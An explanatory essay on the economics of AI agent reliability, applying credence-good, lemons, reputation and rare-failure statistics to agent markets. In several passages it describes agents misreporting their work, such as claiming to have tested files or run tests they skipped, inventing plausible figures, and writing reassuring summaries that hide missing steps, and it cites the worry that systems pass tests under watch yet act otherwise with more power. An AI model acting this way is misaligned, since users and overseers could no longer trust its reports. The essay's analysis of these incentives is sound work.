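# Experience goods, credence goods and the reliability of AI agents

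## What buyers can and cannot learn about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running code or sending messages, rather than only answering. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers' email, book travel and keep accounts. Buyers want an agent to be reliable, which means that it does the task as asked and does no damage along the way. Reliability is harder to check than price, which the buyer can read on a web page. A month of use will show roughly how often the agent puts an invoice in the wrong folder, but the buyer may never find out how often it enters a wrong figure that nobody checks.

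Economists have studied hidden quality of this sort since about 1970, mostly in markets for used cars, packaged goods and doctors' services. Customers of AI agents encounter errors every day and can switch suppliers, so sellers have a reason to reduce those errors. The economists' distinctions help with the now practical question of whether sellers have the same reason to reduce errors that customers never encounter, do not recognise, or are not harmed by themselves.

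### Search, experience and credence attributes

The economist Phillip Nelson drew the first distinction, between search and experience qualities, in a 1970 paper, *Information and Consumer Behavior*, and restated it in *Advertising as Information* (1974). A search quality is one that the buyer can determine by inspection before buying; his example is the style of a dress. The buyer can determine an experience quality, like the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. A shopper who dislikes the dress can decide not to buy it, but with the tuna, the main control is refusing to buy the same brand again, so the sensible strategy is to try a few brands and stay with the best.

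Nelson went on to ask which advertisements a buyer can believe if that is the only control. Buyers can usually believe a claim about what a product is for. Advertising a stomach remedy turns away people with athlete's foot, and selling a real stomach remedy costs the maker no more than selling a fake one. A claim that the remedy is the most soothing carries no information, because the maker of the least soothing one has the same reason to print it. Likewise, a buyer can trust a vendor's statement that an agent processes expense claims, but should give very little weight to the statement that it is the most dependable on the market.

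Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the third class, credence qualities, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers cannot judge these qualities even after use and have to take them on trust, hence the name. The standard example is car repair. The same mechanic diagnoses the fault and fixes it, and the customer can see that the car runs again but lacks the expertise to tell whether it needed the new part. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (2020), Chiu and Karni argue that sellers persistently tend to prescribe more than the problem requires because they know more than the customer about what is needed and because getting diagnosis and repair in one place costs less.

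Some evidence indicates that informed buyers get different treatment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may also differ from other patients in health and habits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

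Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, and the difference matters for agents. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes both. In the usage it adopts, the buyer does not know what he needs but can observe how much he benefited from the purchase. In the other, the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell, or can tell only at great expense, whether he got it, as with organic food or electricity from a low-emissions plant.

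Agents can raise both difficulties. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a slow program, and the agent succeeds but rewrites thirty files when changing one would have been enough. As in the mechanic's case, a user who pays by the amount of computing has no easy way to know that most of the bill was unnecessary. Now suppose the agent was supposed to test all thirty files and reported that it had, but tested only twenty. Here the user knew what they wanted and did not get it. From here on, "credence" has this second meaning, which is the one that fits unreliability.

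A product usually has search, experience and credence attributes. The size of a can of tuna is a search attribute, its taste is an experience attribute, and whether the fishing boat used dolphin-friendly methods is a credence attribute, since the tuna tastes the same either way. An agent's price and the list of programs it connects to are search attributes. Its speed on the buyer's own work, its manners and its everyday mistakes are experience attributes. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that AI services also have a substantial credence component, because a user may be unable to verify an answer even after acting on it. It also cautions that an AI provider, unlike a mechanic, may not tailor its service to each customer. Most agent errors can therefore persist without the seller cheating anyone, because the seller gains little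 from removing a fault that customers do not notice.

### The lemons problem

If buyers cannot tell reliable agents from unreliable ones, the reliable ones can disappear from the market. For example, suppose a reliable agent is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $80 to supply, while an unreliable one is worth $40 and costs $20. If each kind makes up half of the supply, buyers will offer the average value, $70. At that price, the seller of an unreliable agent makes $50, but the seller of a reliable one would lose $10 and so leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only unreliable agents remain, and the price falls to $40 or below. Reliable agents are no longer sold, even though a sale at $90 would benefit both buyer and seller.

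The outcome depends on the fraction *q* of agents that are reliable. Buyers will offer 40 + 60*q* dollars, which covers the reliable seller's cost of $80 only when *q* is at least two thirds. Even above that level, the market is fragile if sellers can choose which kind to supply. Any one seller could save $60 a sale by switching to the unreliable agent, and the price would hardly move because it follows the average of the whole market.

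This is the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad car. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, modelled it with used cars and reached a more drastic result, in which no car is sold even though buyers value cars more than their owners do. In the model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

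In Akerlof's account, a car's owner has a good idea whether it is a lemon after driving it for a while. The lemons problem therefore requires only that buyers not know the car's quality when they buy it, so it can arise without a credence attribute. Whether buyers can learn the quality afterwards depends on whether it is an experience or a credence attribute.

The remedies Akerlof listed include guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying less in future; and licensing, as with doctors and barbers. Customers must notice a defect before they can claim on a guarantee or abandon a brand, so neither remedy does much about a defect that no customer detects. Licensing is a form of certification, in which a third party vouches for a quality that buyers cannot check themselves. Certification can work without the buyer noticing anything,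 provided that the certifier can measure the quality and buyers believe the certifier.

### Why software security looked like a lemons market

Computer security is the closest precedent. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that insecurity is due at least as much to perverse incentives as to missing technical measures, and counts unequal information among the causes. A customer comparing two programs can see their features and prices but not the flaws that an attacker will later use. A vendor who spends a year removing those flaws releases a later, more expensive product that looks the same. *A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) describes the Secustick, a USB memory stick that was supposed to erase itself after a set number of wrong passwords. Its maker claimed that the French intelligence service had commissioned and approved it, and that many militaries and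 banks used it. Schneier was unimpressed by the product, but a buyer could have used it for years without discovering its shortcomings, because the lock matters only when a thief tries it.

Financial Cryptography's blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes the lemons diagnosis, arguing that a lemons market needs an informed seller and that sellers of security know as little as their customers. It cites a survey in which companies rated their security controls as about equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The objection has force, but it does not make the outcome much better. If both sides are equally ignorant, the market in Akerlof's model no longer collapses, and trade continues at a price that reflects expected quality. But no seller can earn a premium for quality that neither side can measure, so sellers still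 have little reason to invest in it. Sellers of AI agents fall between these two cases. They know more than any one buyer because they have test results and records of use, but they may know no more than the buyer about a failure that their tests do not cover.

### Two expectations about AI agents

Users can discover an agent's faults sooner than they could the Secustick's. A programmer who asks an agent for a change runs the program a few minutes later, and if it crashes, she knows where the change came from. An error that the user notices soon and traces to the agent is a visible failure. Nelson's control, the refusal to buy again, is about as strong as it can be for visible failures, because customers use agents constantly, renew their subscriptions every month and can switch to a rival product that does much the same job. Copies of an agent are also far more alike than used cars are,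 so customers can learn more from each other's bad experiences. On this view, competition removes visible failures because sellers who don't fix them lose customers.

The best-known argument of this kind is by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that an AI system will have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone trusts it with a consequential decision, and that a system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail at that earlier stage. On this account, organisations use small jobs to screen systems for large ones. This is a weaker claim than that competition makes agents reliable in general. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the temptation to skimp on safety to vary by industry, and they want regulation by sector to deal with it. Screening through small jobs also catches only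 the faults that show up in them. It will often miss a fault that appears only when an agent has wide permissions, or once in a hundred thousand tasks.

The opposite expectation is that commercial pressure removes the faults that are easily seen and leaves the rest. Writers on AI usually trace this idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he argued that machine learning greatly improves our ability to reach goals we can measure, because trial and error works on those, and does much less for goals we cannot. For example, it helps more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime. A society can therefore lose control over the goals it cannot measure while every indicator improves.

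In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared testing an AI system to testing the cyclist Lance Armstrong for drugs. Both a clean rider and one who is good at passing tests would produce a clean result. Karnofsky also worried that a system's good behaviour under close control may be a poor guide to its behaviour when it has more power.

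Christiano and Karnofsky were not writing about customers choosing between products, but their argument can be extended to them. Customers, like a laboratory's test suite, miss some failures, and they are a cruder check. When an agent cannot finish a task, the user is annoyed if it stops and reports the problem, but many users are content if it reports success. A seller who relies on complaints and cancellations to decide what to change could therefore end up with fewer visible failures and more hidden ones without anybody intending it, though whether this happens is an empirical question.

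The two sides agree about visible failures but disagree about whether the work that removes them also removes hidden ones. Pressure from customers to fix a crash today would also help prevent a wiped disk next year if both failures had the same cause, such as the agent losing track of its instructions, but not if their causes were separate.

### Four reasons why use may not reveal the failure rate

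An AI agent's failures can be hidden from buyers in several ways, which call for different remedies. A buyer who uses an agent every day may still not learn how often it goes wrong, because the failures give no visible sign, are rare, affect somebody else, or have causes that nobody can identify.

A silent failure is an error that the user does not recognise even after using the result. For example, an agent preparing a report on a company's suppliers might fill in a plausible revenue figure for a supplier whose accounts it could not open, and the manager might find the report sensible and act on it. Zhang and colleagues mention fabricated citations in a fluent answer and programs that fail only in unusual cases. Repeated use does not reveal such errors, because a hundred reports with invented figures leave the manager as satisfied as a hundred accurate ones, and perhaps more so if the accurate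 reports leave missing figures blank. Somebody would have to check a sample of the figures against the original accounts, which takes much of the labour that the agent was meant to save.

Other failures are too rare for a single buyer to learn how likely they are. If a coding agent with access to a company's live systems runs a command that deletes the customer database, the company notices within minutes and can find the command in the log. But it could not have known the probability beforehand. Several hundred uneventful sessions look much the same whether the agent does this once in ten thousand sessions or once in a million, and a single firm is unlikely to use the agent enough to tell those rates apart. All customers together may have enough experience, if they report it. Even then, the public tends to hear about the deletions but not the number of sessions without one, so outsiders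 cannot compute a failure rate.

External harm is damage borne by someone other than the agent's buyer or seller. Suppose a user tells an agent to find the cheapest spare part, and the agent sends so many requests to a small shop's website that the site goes down for an afternoon. The user gets the part at a good price. The shopkeeper notices the outage but is not a customer of the agent's seller, so has no subscription to cancel. Computer security has long had this problem, because people who connect insecure machines to the internet, like air polluters, do not bear all of the harm they cause. External harm also differs from the other conditions in that information alone may not fix it. A user who knew exactly how often the agent takes down other people's websites would still have little selfish reason to pay for a better agent.

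The last difficulty is attribution. Suppose a software company has an agent answer its support email from March, raises its prices in April, and finds in June that fewer customers are renewing. The company sees and bears the loss, but the cause may be curt or mistaken replies by the agent, the new prices, or a competitor's launch. Unless the company kept some customers with human staff for comparison, it will not be able to tell these causes apart even after months of using the agent, and it may keep paying for a poor agent or drop a good one.

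Of these conditions, only silence makes reliability a credence attribute in the strict sense. A buyer notices a deleted database, but could not have learned in time how likely the deletion was. The looser term "credence-like" can cover any failure whose rate buyers cannot learn from their own use, whichever of the four conditions is responsible. Several conditions can also apply at once. Suppose an agent writes a web shop's login page and leaves a security hole in it. The page works, so the owner sees nothing wrong, and attackers never find most such holes. If an attacker does find this one, the shop's customers have their card details stolen. By then two employees and another agent have edited the same file, which makes the hole hard to trace to the first agent.

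## Economic models of when visible failures discipline sellers

When a customer cancels a subscription, the seller loses the profit it would have made in later months. The prospect of that loss deters the seller from letting quality slip only if the loss is larger than the savings. Economists worked out this condition around 1980, with goods such as hamburgers and household appliances in mind. It applies well to an AI agent's everyday mistakes, but less well to failures that few customers see.

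### The reputation condition

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how far the threat of lost business can make a seller keep its promises if no court enforces them and managers do not value honesty for its own sake. Their model assumes that buyers know which firm made the product. If a firm gives even one customer worse quality than it promised, all customers know by the next period and never forget, and none of them will pay that firm again for quality they cannot check in advance.

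The threat of losing future sales is not enough to deter cheating, because competition normally pushes the price down to cost, including an ordinary return on capital. A seller at that price earns nothing extra on future sales, so it loses nothing when they disappear, while cheating brings a profit today. Buyers who understand this pay only for the quality they can verify before buying, and nobody supplies anything better. Sellers keep supplying good quality only if the price stays far enough above cost that the future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money" that buyers pay the seller.

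Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1983, reduces the condition to one line. Let a reliable agent cost *c* a month to supply and a careless one *c*₀, let *p* be the price of a reliable agent, and let *r* be the monthly interest rate. A seller who secretly supplies the careless agent for a month and then leaves the market makes *p* − *c*₀ once. A seller who stays honest makes *p* − *c* every month, which is worth (1 + *r*)/*r* times that amount today. Honesty pays when the second sum is at least as large as the first, and this simplifies to

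*p* − *c* ≥ *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

So the monthly premium must cover the interest on the money that the seller could save by cheating. If a reliable agent costs the seller $30 a month to provide and a careless one costs $20, cheating saves $10 a month, and at an interest rate of 1% a month a premium of 10 cents is enough. The premium only makes up for the seller's initial loss. Buyers pay a newcomer the careless agent's price of $20 until it has proved itself, so it loses $10 in its first month, and 10 cents a month from then on is worth exactly $10.

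The premium is only ten cents because buyers discover a cut in quality within a month. Shapiro relaxed that assumption too, giving safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to detect even after purchase. If buyers discover a cut in quality with probability *m* each month, the required premium becomes (*r*/*m*)(*c* − *c*₀). It is $10 when the monthly chance of discovery is one in a hundred, and $100 when it is one in a thousand. If customers would pay $40 a month more for a reliable agent than for a careless one, and the reliable agent costs $10 more to supply, at most $30 is left for the premium. Once the monthly chance of discovery falls below one in 300, the premium needed to keep the seller honest exceeds $30, so customers would not accept the price.

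For everyday errors, *m* is close to one, and the model supports the optimistic view of agents. For rare failures, the result depends on whether customers share what they know. Suppose a careless agent destroys a customer's data once in 10,000 sessions. A customer who runs 20 sessions a month would wait about 500 months on average to see this happen, but among 100,000 such customers it would happen about 200 times a month. The market for reliable agents fails if customers learn only from their own experience, but it can work if they hear about one another's losses. Customers in these models also eventually observe quality itself, whereas real customers see only outcomes. Because careful sellers have accidents too, one deleted database does not prove that a seller was careless.

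How much buyers learn from each other's experience depends partly on what the marketplace records. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models buyers who learn from the inspections and purchases of earlier buyers. In some cases, more thorough inspection left the market worse informed in the long run, because the platform recorded only whether a supplier had passed, not which check it had failed. Buyers then gave up on suppliers who would have suited them. A star rating for agents would have a similar problem, because it wouldn't show whether a low score reflected a slow reply or a deleted database.

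Klein and Leffler's other assumptions are also doubtful for agents. If buyers cannot tell which firm was at fault, the whole industry loses sales and no single firm has much reason to take care. This could easily happen when one company builds an agent on another company's model. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) lists assigning blame and telling consumers how an agent is likely to fail among the unsolved problems of agent markets. Cheating is also more profitable in a young market, where many customers are new and have not heard about past cheating. But a seller who expects demand to grow has more future profit to lose. A start-up that knows it will soon run out of money has no such profit at stake, so its customers should trust it less.

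A seller also gains more from cheating if it can serve many more customers at the inflated price. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5% per period, some price premium will keep sellers honest as long as a cheating firm would not increase its output by more than 20 times what an honest one would sell. They thought larger increases would be unusual for ordinary goods. Copying software costs less than building another washing machine, so a seller of AI agents might be able to expand more, although an agent still uses computing power on every task.

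Buyers can also look at what a seller has already spent. An expensive sign with the firm's name on it is worthless to anyone else, so the firm forfeits it, like a deposit, if customers leave. An agent developer that has spent heavily on its name similarly has more to lose than one that rents its computers by the month. Nelson gave buyers little reason to believe an advertisement that calls an agent the most dependable on the market, but on Klein and Leffler's account the cost of the campaign can still be informative, because the developer will recover it only from premiums on future sales. This reassures buyers only about faults that would drive customers away.

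### How much of the harm comes back to the seller

The reputation condition treats quality as a single thing that the seller either maintains or cuts. In practice, a developer chooses among hundreds of possible fixes, and the incentive to make each one depends on how much of the harm from that failure the developer bears. Suppose a failure does harm *H*, users notice it and attribute it to the agent with probability *d*, and the seller then loses profit *k* because customers leave. The seller loses *dk* per failure on average, so it bears the fraction *dk*/*H* of the harm. The figures below are invented to illustrate how widely this fraction can vary.

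| Failure | Harm *H* | Probability *d* | Seller's loss *k* | Share borne, *dk*/*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor error | $2 | 0.9 | $1 | 45% |
| Wrong figure that hardly anyone checks | $5,000 | 0.01 | $5,000 | 1% |
| Severe failure, one customer leaves | $100,000 | 0.8 | $5,000 | 4% |
| Severe failure, publicity drives away 1,000 such customers | $100,000 | 0.8 | $5,000,000 | 4,000% |

Suppose a safeguard costs $500,000 a year and prevents ten severe failures that would together have done $1 million of harm. The safeguard is worth building, but if the developer would lose only one customer worth $4,000 after each failure, it saves just $40,000 by preventing them. A developer that considers only its own profits will not build the safeguard. Such failures are underpriced, meaning that the seller's expected loss from each one is smaller than the expected harm.

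Now suppose that each of these failures makes the news and drives away 1,000 customers. The developer expects to lose $4 million each time, 40 times the harm, and would pay up to $40 million a year to prevent ten of them. This excess caution may also hurt customers, for example if the developer stops the agent from deleting anything or makes it ask permission at every step.

The seller's loss equals the harm when it loses 25 customers. Its average loss can also be close to the harm when publicity is uncertain. If one severe failure in 40 becomes a scandal and each of the others drives away a single customer, the average loss is about $104,000. Whether the seller loses less or more than the harm from rare severe failures therefore depends on how often somebody traces them to the agent and how many other customers hear about it, not on severity alone. A small developer has a further reason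 to give a scandal less weight, because it cannot lose more than the company is worth.

The fraction counts only what happens after a failure, so it understates the pressure on sellers to reduce visible errors. A customer who knows that an agent makes five $2 errors a month will pay $10 a month less for it than for a flawless one. The seller therefore bears the harm through a lower price, even if no one cancels. Customers do not know the rate of the severe failure, so they cannot deduct the expected harm from what they will pay. Harm to outsiders does not lower the price in this way at all, and *k* is close to zero unless the victims can obtain publicity or compensation.

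### When work on visible faults displaces other work

A developer has a limited number of engineers, so a strong reward for fixing one kind of fault can make another kind worse. In the standard model of this, from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an employee has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured duty draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on the test and less on everything it leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses.

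The model also gives the right size for the bonus. If the worker does not mind risk, the best reward for an hour of measured work is

*B*₁ − *sB*₂,

where *B*₁ is the value of an hour of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and *s* is the number of unmeasured hours that the worker drops for each extra measured hour. Suppose that an hour spent on visible faults is worth $100, that an hour spent on hidden faults is worth $300, and that each extra hour on the first displaces half an hour of the second. The formula gives 100 − 150, or minus $50. The employer would do better to pay no bonus for fixing visible faults, because each hour it buys costs more in neglected work than it brings in.

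The result depends on the sign of *s*. If effort on visible faults makes work on hidden ones easier, so that each hour spent on visible faults brings an extra half hour of work on hidden ones, *s* is minus one half and the best reward rises to $250. A single repair can fix both kinds of fault if they have the same cause. But an engineer who trains the agent to write more reassuring summaries may reduce complaints while making missing steps harder for users to notice. The theory does not establish which kind of work is more common.

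An employer who sees that a bonus is distorting the work can go back to a fixed wage, but thousands of customers who switch suppliers whenever an agent crashes cannot agree to react less strongly so that developers will pay more attention to hidden faults affecting their databases. A developer's managers can reserve time for those faults, but they have to justify the expense out of revenue from the same customers.

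### A market in which few users understand the certificate

Third-party testing could reveal hidden quality, but only if buyers know how to use the results. Zhang and colleagues, whose preprint treats AI services as partly credence goods, model this problem. Two firms each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality AI system. The high-quality system makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed outlay to develop. A firm that chooses it can then pay for certification, which includes audits and standardised test reports. The model assumes that certification is truthful. Finally, the firms set their prices. Users are somewhat attached to one firm or the other, perhaps because of habit or connected software, so a small price difference does not make all of them switch.

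Only a fraction of users understand the certificate, although a firm can spend more on it to raise that fraction. Users who understand it fully value the reduction in errors when they choose a supplier. The others ignore the reduction and choose on price and speed, but they benefit from it just as much if they happen to use the better system. Firms therefore earn a return on perceived quality rather than actual quality.

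A firm's profit from upgrading can be much smaller than the total gain to users and firms. Suppose that the better system saves each user $20 a month in errors, that its slowness costs the user $2, and that it costs $4 more to run. The true gain is $14. If 40% of users understand the certificate, the average perceived advantage is 0.4 × 20 − 2 = $6, or $2 after the extra running cost. Suppose also that when both firms sell the low-quality system, each serves half the market and makes $10 per user served. A firm that upgrades can raise its price and will attract 53% of users. Before the cost of the certificate, its profit rises by only 69 cents per user in the market, while users and firms together gain about $7.46. If the system costs $3 per user to develop, neither firm will develop it, even though users and firms together would be $4.46 better off if one did.

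Zhang and colleagues call this region of development costs a quality trap, in which both firms stay at low quality although it would be better if one of them offered high quality. They distinguish it from a lemons market, where owners of existing products know which are good and which are bad. Here the firms choose what to build and find that reliability does not pay. Easier switching does not necessarily solve the problem, because customers who can move freely still choose by the quality they perceive. In the worked case, halving users' attachment to their suppliers raises the reward for upgrading only from 69 to 71 cents.

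Better certification changes this calculation by raising the share of users who can reward quality. If 80% of users in the worked case understood the certificate, upgrading would bring the first firm $3.89, more than the $3 cost. The second firm would then gain only $2.78 by upgrading, so it would not follow, and the market would have one dependable supplier and one cheap one.

Liability can lead sellers to improve quality even if users understand nothing. If the share stays at 40% but legal claims cost the seller of the low-quality system $10 more per user than the seller of the better one, both firms upgrade, because the gain is $4.80 for the first and $3.20 for the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that liability pushes the market towards high quality in general, though it may also eliminate the arrangement with one supplier of each kind. They warn that too much liability could keep useful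 services off the market or lead systems to refuse reasonable requests, and that courts may be unable to trace some harms to a provider. As one compromise, they suggest reducing liability for firms that pass an audit.

A minimum standard bans the low-quality system. In the worked case, both firms pay the $3 and the total gain is 14 − 6 = $8. For people who use the system to brainstorm, and value fewer errors at only $8 a month, the same rule produces a loss of $4. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour standards for particular uses, such as medicine, over a standard for everything. Shapiro's model provides another argument for standards, which holds even if buyers are never surprised by what they get. A higher minimum reduces how much a seller can save by cheating. If the law raised minimum quality so that the cheapest agent cost $25 a month to supply instead of $20, the premium needed to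 keep the seller of the $30 agent honest would halve, but customers content with the $20 agent could no longer buy it.

The duopoly model leaves out repeat business, so it suits failures that users do not learn about from experience and is of little use for visible ones. Its uninformed users draw no conclusion from a high price or a missing certificate, whereas Klein and Leffler's buyers read a high price as a sign that the seller has something to lose. If real users are somewhere in between, the trap is smaller than in the worked case. The model also assumes that all the harm falls on users. Adding harm to outsiders would make the trap larger, because even users who understood the certificate perfectly would not pay to protect outsiders.

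### Agents that hire other agents

Some of the buyers in these markets will be agents. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, considers a planning agent reviewing a contract. It hires another agent from a public registry to summarise the clauses in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. The summary is well written but confuses the two parties, and the planning agent copies it into the final document. Mittal points out that the common protocols for such hiring let an agent list its skills and how to call them, but have no field for how often it succeeds. Errors also accumulate as agents delegate further. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the final answer is right about 61% of the time.

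The paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements. It includes a simulation in which a market's reliability either collapses to 55% or stays near 92%, but Mittal chose both levels in advance, so the simulation only illustrates the argument. Mittal argues that reliable and unreliable agents become distinguishable when the cost of keeping up a false claim exceeds the gain from making it. Losing a good reputation is part of that cost. If the seller is patient and the interest rate is 1% per period, reputation alone is enough when the chance of detection is more than about 1% per period. This fits Shapiro's formula, in which the required premium rises to the whole saving from cheating as the chance of detection falls to the interest rate.

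An agent may check suppliers more diligently than a person would. Mittal suggests that it could first send a supplier tasks whose answers it already knows, and Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents that interview other agents before their owners switch to them. Good test tasks are expensive to design, and it would be wasteful for every buyer to repeat the tests, so Mittal proposes that an independent party test a supplier and issue a signed result that many buyers can use. The result would expire whenever the supplier changes the model behind its service. Such tests work best for frequent errors on tasks with known answers, which are the errors buyers were most likely to discover anyway. Asking several agents and taking the majority answer is of limited help, because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

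Mittal gives two accounts of what suppliers know, and they are in tension. In the formal model, each supplier knows whether it is reliable, and an unreliable one claims to be reliable because it loses nothing by doing so. Elsewhere, Mittal describes the typical overclaim as an honest report of a mistaken belief and concedes that a supplier cannot fully assess itself. A penalty for lying works on a supplier that knows its claim is false, but one that believes its claim will change it only if somebody tests it.

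### When the seller does not know either

A market for AI agents is a lemons market only if sellers know more than buyers about the agents' quality, and a developer may know no more than its customers about its agent's rarest failures.

Suppose two developers sell agents. One agent destroys a customer's data once in 10,000 sessions and the other once in a million, but neither developer knows which agent is which. Each incident costs the customer $100,000, so the expected damage is $10 a session for the worse agent and 10 cents for the better one. Customers who think either agent is equally likely to be the worse one will pay $5.05 less per session than they would for an agent that never destroyed data. The market does not unravel, but the developer of the worse agent could save its customers an expected $9.90 a session by matching the better one, and it could not prove the improvement to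 them or even confirm that it had made one.

Remedies for unequal information do little when developers do not know their own agents' failure rates. A developer cannot disclose a rate it does not know. A guarantee still compensates the victim, but offering one no longer distinguishes the better agent, because both developers would expect the same number of claims. Liability works better, since a court can order compensation after a failure even if nobody knew the odds in advance. It also gives developers a reason to find out the odds. A duty to disclose only what developers already know could have the opposite effect, because a developer could avoid disclosure by not measuring the rate.

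A developer probably knows more about some of its agent's failures than others. It can estimate how often the agent claims to have run tests that it skipped by checking a sample of its own records. If it keeps the estimate private, this is a lemons problem, and disclosure or an outside audit could help. But the developer may not know how often the agent would wipe a disk under a combination of permissions that its engineers never tried. Even when buyer and seller are equally ignorant at first, the seller can gain an information advantage as it accumulates records of use.

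Until then, measurement has to come before disclosure or certification, and a modest testing programme is not enough. The agent that destroys data once in 10,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of completing 2,000 test sessions without a loss, so both developers could honestly publish the same clean result.

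## How much use it takes to detect a rare failure

The clean result from 2,000 test sessions illustrates a general limit on what anyone can conclude from a record without failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability *p*, and that tasks are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so such a record is evidence against high rates. By the usual convention, it rules out every rate at which the record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains solves

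(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The result is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean tasks and about one in 1,000 after 3,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but we cannot establish that from the record alone.

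A short test can miss a rare failure. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robots that reuse stored skills, required each skill to complete 100 runs without a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing this test, and one that aborts in 2% has a 13% chance. Two development campaigns for the same task, placing a phone on a stand, had statistically almost indistinguishable results, but one passed with no aborts and the other failed with one. One of the seven skills that passed later aborted in use.

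### One user, 5,000 tasks a year

Suppose a user gives an agent 20 tasks a day on 250 days a year, or 5,000 tasks a year. In one task out of five, the agent makes a minor error that costs $2 to fix, and in one out of 100,000 it destroys $100,000 worth of data. The user sees the minor error four times a day on average, but has about a 95% chance (0.99999^5,000) of going a whole year without seeing the severe failure.

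After a year without failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 1,667 on the failure rate, which is 60 times the true rate. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 tasks without a failure, or 60 years of use. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of completing that many tasks without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in six million tasks.

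Choosing between two sellers takes longer still. Suppose a rival's agent destroys data half as often, and the user wants a test that has an 80% chance of detecting this difference (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally good agents. With failure rates *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, the standard approximation for a two-sided test requires

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) / (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)²

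tasks with each agent. For rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, this comes to about 4.7 million tasks with each. The test would also destroy data about 70 times, at a cost of some $7 million. For the minor error, a similar calculation gives about 200 tasks.

| | Minor error | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per task | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of each | $2 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost per task | $0.40 | $1.00 |
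| Expected number in a year | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Tasks with each agent to detect a rival with half the rate | about 200 | about 4.7 million |
| Time with each agent at 20 tasks a day | 10 working days | about 940 years |

The severe failure costs more on average, $5,000 a year against $2,000, although in 19 years out of 20 the user pays nothing for it. Another seller might offer an agent that makes half as many minor errors but destroys data twice as often. Switching to it would save the user an average of 20 cents a task on minor errors and add a dollar a task in losses from destroyed data. During the first year, the user will probably see about 500 fewer errors and has a 90% chance of losing no data, so most users who made this bad trade would be pleased with it. They can make this mistake without misjudging small probabilities, because their own experience gives them almost no evidence of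 how often either agent destroys data.

Average scores can also hide the severe failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for this reason. Its separate safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity, which is the right way to calculate an expected cost. But severity ranges only fourfold, from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to 1 for a high-severity one, while the lost database costs 50,000 times as much as a minor error. If the lost database were the only violation, it would lower the safety score by 0.00001.

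### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this reasonable because even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they doubted anyone could show that a program met it.

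Their argument concerns how far a clean test should change an observer's beliefs. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the program then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer can claim more only by starting with strong beliefs, based for example on the design or on the maker's previous products. Littlewood and Strigini examined such evidence, including mathematical proofs, and concluded that it helps but is not enough to justify claims of such high reliability.

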